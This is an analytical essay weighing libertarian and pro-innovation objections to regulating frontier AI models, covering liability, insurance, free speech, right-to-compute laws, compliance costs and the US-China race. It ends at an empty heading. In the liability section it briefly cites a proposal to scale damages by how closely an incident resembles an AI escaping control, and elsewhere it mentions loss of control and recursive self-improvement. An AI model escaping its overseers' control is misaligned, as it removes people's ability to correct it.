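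Thierer replies that precautions carry risks too. Nuclear power is his main example of a technology that excessive caution nearly killed, and The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* adds that its growth might have prevented much of climate change. This is a fair warning against counting only the risks of a technology and not those of restricting it. But it also implies that the two sets of risks must be weighed against each other, which a presumption in favour of innovation cannot settle alone.

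### Who has to prove what

The case for starting from freedom is partly moral. The Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), a letter to Ohio legislators, describes computing as the modern extension of the freedom to think, build and create. The practical case, which Thierer takes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, rests on trial and error. Wildavsky observed that people cannot act at all if they must first know how everything will turn out. Meanwhile, the dangers they already face continue because nobody is allowed to try a remedy.

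The lawyer Marc Friedman sets a stricter burden of proof than Thierer does. In *Freedom First*, Friedman (2026) wrote that anyone who would restrict freedom in the name of safety must show that the restriction is necessary, narrowly tailored and unlikely to concentrate power. He called this a high bar and said it should be one.

Trial and error is easiest to defend when the errors harm only people who agreed to take part. A company that releases a model and the customers who pay for it have accepted some risk, but a person who falls ill from a pathogen that a stranger designed with the model has not. Libertarians have to take this problem seriously because they believe that people may do as they like only if they do not harm others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society may forbid acts that merely risk harming others, as long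 as it compensates the people the ban disadvantages.

The usual reply is that everything imposes some risk on bystanders, and that nobody could drive a car if anyone who might be hurt had a veto. That is true, but it only shows that the acceptable level of risk is above zero. Drivers are subject to speed limits, licensing and compulsory insurance, and few libertarians think these rules make driving impossible.

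A second, practical difficulty is that critics may be unable to meet the burden of proof, however dangerous a model is, if developers have no duty to test it or share what they find. Finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires testing it, and before release the developer controls who can do that. A libertarian could answer by accepting a duty of disclosure, as Thierer's ranking of remedies allows, but it is much harder to defend demanding evidence from critics while giving developers a right to withhold it.

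### What regulators cannot know

The claim about regulators' ignorance goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can collect it. Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to technology law in *Law Proofing the Future*. Legislators would need detailed, constantly changing local knowledge to write good rules for AI, and because they lack it, they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized".

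The essay in The Daily Economy argues that pressure from users would regulate AI companies instead. Users send these companies billions of queries and millions of corrections. When a product misleads or harms people, the company patches it, withdraws it or loses customers. In the essay's example, a teenager becomes obsessed with an AI avatar and suffers for it. Public outcry follows, every other user decides whether to stay, and the company "must respond or perish". The essay argues that no oversight board could gather as much information or act on it so fast.

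Thierer offers a case from the early 2000s. Free World Dialup, an American startup, had a way to make free voice calls over the internet, and its lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply. The commission agreed after 18 months, which was quick for the agency. Skype's foreign founders, who had not asked any regulator, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. A regulator can therefore do damage through delay even when it rules in a company's favor.

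All this makes a good argument against officials choosing which uses of AI to permit. A list drawn up in 2020 would have left out most of what the public now does with chatbots. But a rule against helping to make biological weapons doesn't depend on such a forecast, because a regulator who knows almost none of a model's valuable uses can still know that this isn't one of them. Defenders of the knowledge argument can still object that even a narrow rule may delay or deter a model on which people would have built things nobody has thought of, and that those losses never show up in any statistics.

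Market feedback also has a gap, because it comes from customers and not from the people they use a model to harm. A customer who buys a model to break into other people's computers may be very satisfied with it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, criticizes the libertarian position from the right in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). He argues that companies seeking profit will not reliably protect privacy, competition or civil liberties, and that delay in acting on social media allowed harms and market power to become nearly irreversible. Thayer doesn't favor heavy regulation either, and wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access.

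Hayek's point also fits frontier models less well than markets in general. Knowledge of what people want is dispersed, but only a handful of companies know what an unreleased frontier model can do. A regulator could learn much of what they know by requiring them to report it.

Thierer's remedy for regulatory ignorance is to allow new technology laws but have each one expire after 18 months to two years unless legislators renew it. This would suit AI reasonably well and address Dickinson's worry about "ossification", in which procedure burdens an agency so much that it stops updating its rules.

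### What existing law already reaches

Friedman illustrates the last premise with three examples. Employment law applies if a hiring tool discriminates, fraud law covers someone who uses an AI system to cheat consumers, and someone defamed by a deepfake can sue. Thierer adds contract law, property law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

He relies most on tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for damages. A company needs no permission to sell a dangerous product, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. Judges rule on injuries that have actually happened, and the law adapts case by case. Dickinson makes much the same argument and adds that general laws apply to everyone alike, whether or not they have friends in government, whereas large companies can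 bend special statutes to their advantage.

This premise is often right for harms that arise from a particular use of a model. A bank that discriminates breaks the same law whether or not it uses a model, so a new statute may add little but paperwork. The premise is weaker for harms that start with the model itself. The victim must usually prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. But the injury may also involve a second company that built a product on the model and a criminal who misused that product, and courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime.

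Thierer also wants the law to protect online intermediaries from "punishing liability" for what their users do, and to pursue the wrongdoers directly. A model developer resembles a manufacturer in some ways and an intermediary in others. If the law treats it as an intermediary, victims cannot sue the developer in the cases of misuse that model rules address, even though lawsuits were supposed to take the place of regulation.

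### Liability and insurance instead of licences

Even a perfect court cannot extract money that a company doesn't have. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

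Removing the risk would be worth up to $100 million to society, but only $1 million to the developer. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for small companies, which opponents of regulation most want to protect. Because money cannot compensate people who have died, the size of the company hardly matters for the largest harms.

Some libertarians respond by proposing stronger liability. The economist Robin Hanson, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, suggested in 2023 that developers should be strictly liable, paying for harm even if they had been careful. He would also require them to carry insurance, and would multiply the damages according to how closely an incident resembled the early stages of an AI escaping control. Developers would then pay heavily for even small accidents if their systems showed signs of causing a large one.

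Compulsory insurance fits libertarian principles better than licensing does. No official decides whether a model may exist. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, and one that exaggerates it loses customers to a competitor, whereas a regulator is blamed for disasters but almost never for products that failed to appear. Insurance also makes compensation more certain for the people at risk, because a fund backs the developer's promise to pay. It is also consistent with the knowledge argument, because insurers can try different ways of judging models and abandon the ones that fail.

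Compulsory insurance is hard to apply to AI because insurers price risks from past losses, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. If no insurer will cover a frontier model, requiring insurance amounts to a ban. If insurers cover only the first few billion dollars of damage, the largest harms remain uninsured. US law has dealt with the same problem in nuclear power since 1957 by combining compulsory insurance, a fund to which all reactor operators contribute, and a cap on what the industry must pay. The government also licenses the reactors.

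Liability also creates uncertainty, which libertarians often attribute to regulation. The Daily Economy essay cites the historian Robert Higgs on "regime uncertainty", in which investors hold back because they cannot predict the rules. A company facing open-ended lawsuits cannot predict them either. This may be one reason the bills that followed SB 1047 moved away from liability, the remedy that best fits libertarian theory, and towards transparency.

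### Code and model outputs as speech

A separate argument rests on the First Amendment's protection of speech. Friedman points out that AI systems generate text and make something like editorial decisions about what people see. Laws that require approval of outputs or set official content standards would therefore face close scrutiny from the courts. He likens a licensing scheme for development to a prior restraint, a rule that requires speakers to get permission before they publish. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. Friedman does not think the First Amendment rules out all regulation of AI.

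Courts have accepted parts of this argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The closest parallel to pre-release approval is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which appeals judges ruled in 1999 that export licences for encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

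But protection for code has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, and the judges gave the government more room to regulate a program's function than its expression. A duty to secure a model against theft, or to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, looks much more like a rule about function than one about ideas. Model weights are also a weaker candidate for protection than source code, because programmers read each other's code but nobody can learn what a developer meant by reading billions of numbers.

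The law on model outputs is less developed. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were speech. A developer who has trained a model to express certain values has a better claim to First Amendment protection than one who cannot explain why the model produced a given sentence. Users have a claim too, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

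The free-speech argument is therefore strong against a law requiring models to express particular opinions, but weak against safety duties like those in SB 1047. Its strength against pre-release approval is somewhere in between, and would depend largely on whether officials were judging a model's abilities or the opinions it expresses.

### The right to compute

Some states have tried to write the libertarian burden of proof into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first such statute, requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply nearly the same test to laws that burden fundamental rights, and many laws fail it. The act counts algorithms, machine learning and hardware as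 computational resources, and its definition of government action includes tests and permits, so a Montana law requiring state approval of new models would have to meet this test.

The act then lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list does not mention mass-casualty weapons, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would surely regard preventing mass death as compelling. The argument would be over whether a particular rule was necessary and narrow enough.

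The same Montana act also requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with an AI system to write a risk management policy, though only after deploying the system. An earlier version would have required the ability to shut the system down.

The act binds only state and local government, so it would not affect any of the frontier AI bills before Congress. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, seems to have valued it partly as a signal. He told Pluribus News, in *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that he wanted people to notice Montana going the opposite way. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves.

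The American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, which writes model bills for state legislators, has adopted the idea. It says that such a law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government", and it denies that the law gives bad actors a blank cheque. Other states have been slower to act:

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Montana | Became law in 2025 |
| New Hampshire | Went to interim study in 2026 and did not become law |
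| Ohio | A House committee reported an amended bill in June 2026 |
| Idaho | Failed in committee |

The New Hampshire result comes from Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), the Ohio date from FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and the Idaho result from Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*. Gizmodo criticises the laws and notes that they arrived just as large companies are racing to build data centres.

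Ohio's bill would obstruct rules on AI models more than Montana's act does. As introduced, it covered the lawful "use, development, deployment, or possession" of a computational resource, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, whereas Montana's act covers only owning and using one. A company that trains a model is plainly developing something, but courts would have to decide whether it is also "making use" of computers in the sense of the Montana act.

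Both texts protect only lawful activity, which makes the protection partly circular. If a legislature bans releasing untested models, the release is no longer a lawful purpose, and a court would have to decide whether the ban is itself a restriction that needs justifying. A legislature also cannot normally stop a later one from changing an ordinary statute. Montana's legislators tried to avoid this problem by declaring that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression already include the right, but judges have the final say on what a constitution means.

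### The comparison with gun rights

Defenders of technological freedom usually cite the First Amendment. *OSD 384*, a newsletter from the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, instead recommends the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. It grants that AI is dangerous, but argues that the Second Amendment accepts dangerous technology and favours spreading it widely, on the view that its good effects will deal with its bad ones. Speech is a poor model for defending drones, humanoid robots or biochemical research, because no one can plausibly claim that these only express ideas.

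One libertarian argument against regulating AI models does not depend on doubting that they are risky. If only the government and a few companies have powerful models, everyone else has to trust those institutions. People with their own models can look for security weaknesses in their own computers, check official claims and resist surveillance.

Whether the good effects outweigh the bad depends on how much models help attackers compared with defenders. An armed householder may deter a burglar, but owning a capable model does not protect anyone from an engineered virus, at least not in the time it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine. The balance is less clear in computer security, because the same model can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or a defender to repair, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

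Gun law is also less permissive than the comparison suggests. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld an individual right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence, but said its decision cast no doubt on laws that set conditions for the commercial sale of arms. Businesses that manufacture guns for sale need a federal licence. Since 2005, federal law has also shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. A similar AI law would require developers to have a licence and prevent most victims of criminal misuse from suing them, which is the reverse of what most libertarians propose.

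### Reason on the superintelligence ban

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the kind of law that libertarians have been warning about. Besides the permanent ban and the new federal agency, it would pause advanced AI development until the agency has rules in place. Individuals who violate the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

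In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, regardless of any harm they have done. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers.

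The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both of these things, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. Schlangen adds that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so people could go to prison without intending to build anything illegal.

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence is broad too. It includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, even though the word suggests something well beyond human ability. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

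Sanders answers that the companies have supplied the evidence themselves. He wrote that if their leaders admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He and Casar compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Thierer makes an exception for uranium, so the analogy relies on a kind of restriction that libertarians like him already accept. The law can forbid private stocks of uranium before any explosion has happened, and any law that acts before a catastrophe must identify some warning sign and prohibit things that have not yet hurt anyone.

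Schlangen's complaint about punishing systems for what they could do is therefore not enough by itself, unless he would also object to controls on uranium. His complaint about breadth is stronger. Uranium has few private uses, whereas a model that speeds up research may help medicine as much as AI. Much ordinary software might also have a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Better drafting could fix that. Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" confined to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. Such a bill would separate the critics who dislike the wording from those who reject the principle.

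Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, belongs to the first group. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill on the day it appeared because he thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. He also wrote that the country certainly needs an AI agency and may need a pause of several years.

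## The case that regulation costs innovation and national advantage

Someone can accept that the government has the right to restrict dangerous technology and still oppose a rule on AI models because they think it would slow innovation or weaken the country's advantage over others. The Trump administration has relied mainly on this argument. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

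The argument combines three claims:

- Rules delay things that would benefit people, such as new medicines.
- Rules burden small firms more than large ones.
- Rules let China overtake the United States.

A rule can have one of these effects without the others. If a law exempts startups from a safety test, it spares them the expense, but patients still wait for any drug that the test delays. A law that requires a lot of paperwork might overwhelm a startup without delaying a large laboratory's releases.

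### Delayed benefits

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the first claim forcefully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. If AI will help cure diseases, slowing it down means that some people will die whom an earlier cure would have saved. Nobody can name these people, so they have little influence on policy.

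Evidence from drug regulation supports this argument. A 1992 US law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to fund faster drug reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe was about 56,000 years. At least at the margin, waiting for approval had therefore been losing far more years of life than it saved.

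The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose a model leads to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. A 30-day review that delays the treatment by 30 days costs

10,000 × 30/365 ≈ 820 lives

and a 90-day review costs about 2,470. These are large numbers, and the Trump administration faced a choice between these two periods. An early draft of its June 2026 executive order gave the government up to 90 days to look at advanced models before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

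The calculation assumes that delaying the model by a month delays the treatment by a month. That would be true only if everything else the treatment needs were ready before the model. Developing a drug typically takes around ten years, and much of that time goes on clinical trials, which a new model cannot yet replace. A review before public release also need not stop the developer from using the model for research or sharing it with a few hospitals. The number of lives lost to the delay could be anywhere from almost none to the full 820. The loss from a delay would be greater for uses such as software, where people benefit from a better model on the day it comes out.

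The claim also applies to some rules much more than others. It is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, particularly if the regulator has no deadline, but a weak one to a disclosure law like California's SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for permission to release a model.

### Fixed costs and small firms

*How America risks regulating itself out of AI leadership*, an essay from the European free-market foundation ECAEF, argues that large technology firms can absorb the rising costs of legal reviews and audits, but startups and small developers cannot. It concludes that regulation entrenches the dominant firms and keeps out new ones, whatever legislators intended.

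Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A company has to pay a lawyer to read the law and someone to write the required documents, whether it has ten customers or ten million. Suppose a rule costs every developer $500,000 a year. The table below shows that cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary companies, first when the rule applies to everyone and then when it exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

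| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $2 million | 25% | 0 |
| Mid-sized company | $600 million | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Large laboratory | $20 billion | 0.0025% | 0.0025% |

The rule would cost the startup a quarter of its revenue without the exemption, 10,000 times the large laboratory's share. The exemption removes that cost, and the smallest company still covered spends about a tenth of one percent of its revenue. A computing threshold has much the same effect, because few startups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 combines both tests. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above that threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

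The second claim is therefore a good objection to a rule that covers everyone but a weak one to a rule with a sensible threshold. Opponents can still reply that legislators can lower a threshold later, and that investors may worry about that now. Computing thresholds also go out of date. As training gets cheaper, a startup may one day cross a threshold that only the largest companies could reach when the law passed. And many startups build on other companies' models, so they could be harmed indirectly if a developer raised its prices or stopped publishing open-weight models.

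### Fifty sets of rules

Differing state laws can make developers pay the fixed cost of compliance more than once. President Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, especially for startups, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December. He also accused some states of forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models and of regulating business beyond state borders.

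The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose ten states each pass a law that, on its own, would cost the startup described earlier $500,000 a year. If the laws have nothing in common, the startup pays $5 million a year, two and a half times its revenue. If four-fifths of the work for the first law also counts toward each of the others, the first costs $500,000 and the other nine add $100,000 each, for a total of $1.4 million. If following the strictest law everywhere satisfies all ten, the startup pays little more than $500,000. Spending can solve every case except a direct conflict, in which one state requires what another forbids.

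The number of bills is a poor measure of the problem. ECAEF counts more than 600 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, but most bills never pass, and many of those that pass cover matters such as deepfakes or a state's own use of AI. The two best-known state laws on frontier models, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are fairly similar. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025, so a company that complies with one has already done much of the work needed to comply with the other.

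There is still a good argument for making model rules federal. A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. A Colorado hiring law, by contrast, can be limited to employers in Colorado. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March, makes roughly this distinction. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the document describes as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise a developer because someone else broke the law with its model.

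A single national standard could be strict, but under the March framework Congress would create no new federal body to regulate AI and would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. National security agencies would be expected to understand what frontier models can do, partly by consulting developers, but the framework includes no requirement that developers test their models or report incidents. Its "national standard" would therefore have removed the states' main rules on models and replaced them with almost nothing. A federal copy of SB 53 would have worked equally well for companies that only wanted consistent rules.

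In December, without waiting for Congress, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a single national standard partly on the ground that the country is competing with China in an "AI Cold War".

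Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely. People who asked for one national rule may be offered a stricter one than they had in mind.

### What economists have measured

The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with few concessions for small ones, so it is a good test of how a broad technology law affects young firms.

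Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American startups before and after the EU's data protection law took effect. The American startups served as a control group, since general changes in technology investment should have affected them too. Relative to them, European startups closed about 18% fewer deals, and the average deal was about 40% smaller. The fall was larger for newer firms. The data covered only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce the law, so some of the missing deals may have been delayed rather than lost.

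*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and found that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. It also estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of startups because Android apps are sold worldwide, so there was no unaffected group of apps to compare them with. The estimate of the long-run loss also depends on an economic model of which apps would have succeeded.

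A third study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The GDPR thus favoured large firms, as opponents of AI rules predict for their own industry, but most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

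None of these studies was designed to weigh the losses against the gain in privacy, which was the purpose of the law. When an app disappears because it cannot survive without selling its users' data, the developer loses but the users may benefit. The studies are stronger evidence that a broad law reduces the supply of new products than that the law was a mistake.

Exempting small firms avoids some of these effects but can discourage innovation in firms just under the size limit. In France, many labour regulations apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) matched French company records to patents and found that the share of innovating firms dropped sharply just below this threshold. These firms had less reason to innovate because growing would bring them under the rules. The paper estimated that the threshold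 lowers innovation across the economy by a little over 5%, almost entirely by discouraging small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

An AI law with a $500 million threshold should do much less harm of this kind. France has thousands of firms with about 50 employees, but very few AI developers have revenue close to $500 million. In the example above, crossing the threshold costs a company 0.1% of its revenue, which gives it little reason to stop growing. A law that imposed a very large burden at the threshold, such as a mandatory licence that took a year to get, could lead companies to stay below it, as in France.

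Most of the available figures on the cost of AI laws themselves are forecasts. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the EU's AI Act, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a startup with €2 million in annual revenue, setting it up would cost 10% to 17% of that revenue. That is a heavy burden, but the requirement applies only to high-risk uses, and many makers of medical devices or machinery already have such a system.

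Forecasts like these are easy to inflate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) used the Commission's study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The researchers who conducted the Commission's study objected that this prediction assumed nearly all companies would face costs that only some would.

In November 2025 the Commission estimated that its Digital Omnibus package, which covers several laws besides the AI Act, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is small relative to the European economy, but it leaves out products that companies never launch because of regulation, which the GDPR studies suggest are the larger loss.

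Smith connects the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections with a $2.5 trillion fall in technology stocks over the following days. Investors may well have expected tougher rules to reduce profits, though the fall may also have had other causes. Lower expected profits don't necessarily mean less innovation, since a law that made it easier to compete with the largest companies would lower their share prices too.

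### Europe as a warning

Opponents often cite Europe's weak technology industry as proof that regulation holds back innovation. ECAEF points to the Boston Consulting Group's rankings of innovative companies, in which American firms took seven of the top ten places in 2013 and 16 of the top 25 in 2023. Those shares, 70% and 64%, show American dominance but not a growing lead.

Europe lags badly in AI, and the GDPR studies make it likely that regulation is one reason. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that other causes matter more, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, a market still divided by language and national law, and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Europe had few rivals to Google or Amazon long before the GDPR took effect, which supports her argument. Adopting one European law would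 not give the United States these other problems.

### Whether nuclear power is a fair comparison

Thierer's example of nuclear power is a strong historical warning about excessive caution. Air pollution from burning coal kills people every day, while nuclear power kills very few, even counting accidents. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. If fear of reactors led the United States to burn more coal instead, that fear caused more deaths than the reactors did.

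It is less clear that safety rules stopped nuclear power from growing. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that falling productivity on building sites was a major cause of rising costs for American reactors. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, made them cheaper over time by repeating standard designs.

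Accidents did at least as much damage to the nuclear industry as regulatory paperwork. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to close its own. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the power company. Stricter regulation before 2011 might therefore have left the world with more nuclear power today. The comparison between AI and nuclear power supports the case against badly designed precautions, but supporters of AI rules can use it too, because a disaster at one careless company could bring harsh restrictions on all the others.

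AI also differs from nuclear power. A reactor takes years to build, so a rule that changes halfway through can ruin the project, while a developer can retrain or adjust a model in weeks or months. Delaying an AI model usually means that people keep using the previous one, which is much less harmful than the known and deadly alternative to nuclear power. But AI may turn out to be useful in many more ways than electricity from one particular source, in which case stopping it altogether would cause greater losses.

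### Trust and adoption

Supporters of regulation reply that people use a technology more when they trust it, so good rules could speed up innovation. Airline passengers, for example, board without checking the engines because they assume someone else has. A hospital or a bank may want similar assurance before it relies on a model, particularly if it would be held responsible for the model's mistakes.

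The evidence for this reply is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, but 66% already used it regularly. Distrust evidently does not keep most people from using a free and useful product. The survey also can't show whether a law would make anyone trust AI more. The reply is more plausible for cautious institutions than for the general public, but nobody has measured how a rule on AI models would affect either.

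### The race with China

The claim about China has the most influence in Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in June 2026 that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The strongest version of the argument is that the country with the most capable models will have an advantage in war, espionage and trade, and that China's government will not slow down even if America does. On this view, a rule that binds only American companies changes who controls the dangerous technology without eliminating it.

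Trump acted on this reasoning. On 21 May 2026 he called off signing an order on reviewing frontier models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and the country's refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

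#### How much of a lead a rule would cost

How much a rule threatens a lead of six to nine months depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If every American model had to wait 30 days before release and no Chinese model did, the American lead in released models would shrink by one month, to between five and eight months. The delay would not accumulate from one model to the next, because developers can work on the next model while the government reviews the last one.

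A rule that slows research is different, because its effect grows every year. Suppose the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and a rule makes American research 5% slower. The lead then shrinks by

0.05 × 12 months = 0.6 months a year

and a six-month lead lasts ten years. If the rule makes research 20% slower, the lead shrinks by 2.4 months a year and disappears in two and a half years. The China argument is therefore strong against bans, long pauses and anything that takes up a large part of researchers' time. It is much weaker against disclosure duties or a short review, unless one thinks that a single month could decide the contest.

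Chinese companies also face such rules, though people who make this argument tend to assume they don't. Since August 2023 China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is closer to pre-release approval than anything in American law. The Chinese authorities care a great deal about political content, so their rules are not an example to follow for preventing catastrophes, but the Chinese company DeepSeek became a serious competitor while those rules were in force. Some rules on AI models could even protect an American lead. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the United States immediately loses its lead in that model, and SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against theft.

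#### The administration's own caution

The Trump administration has not followed the argument consistently. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and a national security memorandum issued a few days later as a move towards caution, after a period in which companies had a relatively free hand. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the late-September accord with the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the government's arrangements for frontier models as a licensing system in all but name.

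The government had not published the framework behind these arrangements, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. For anyone worried about innovation, this is in some ways worse than a statute, which a startup can read to work out whether it applies. Startups cannot plan around an unpublished framework, and large companies with good contacts in the White House will find out sooner what officials expect.

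#### Rules that bind both countries

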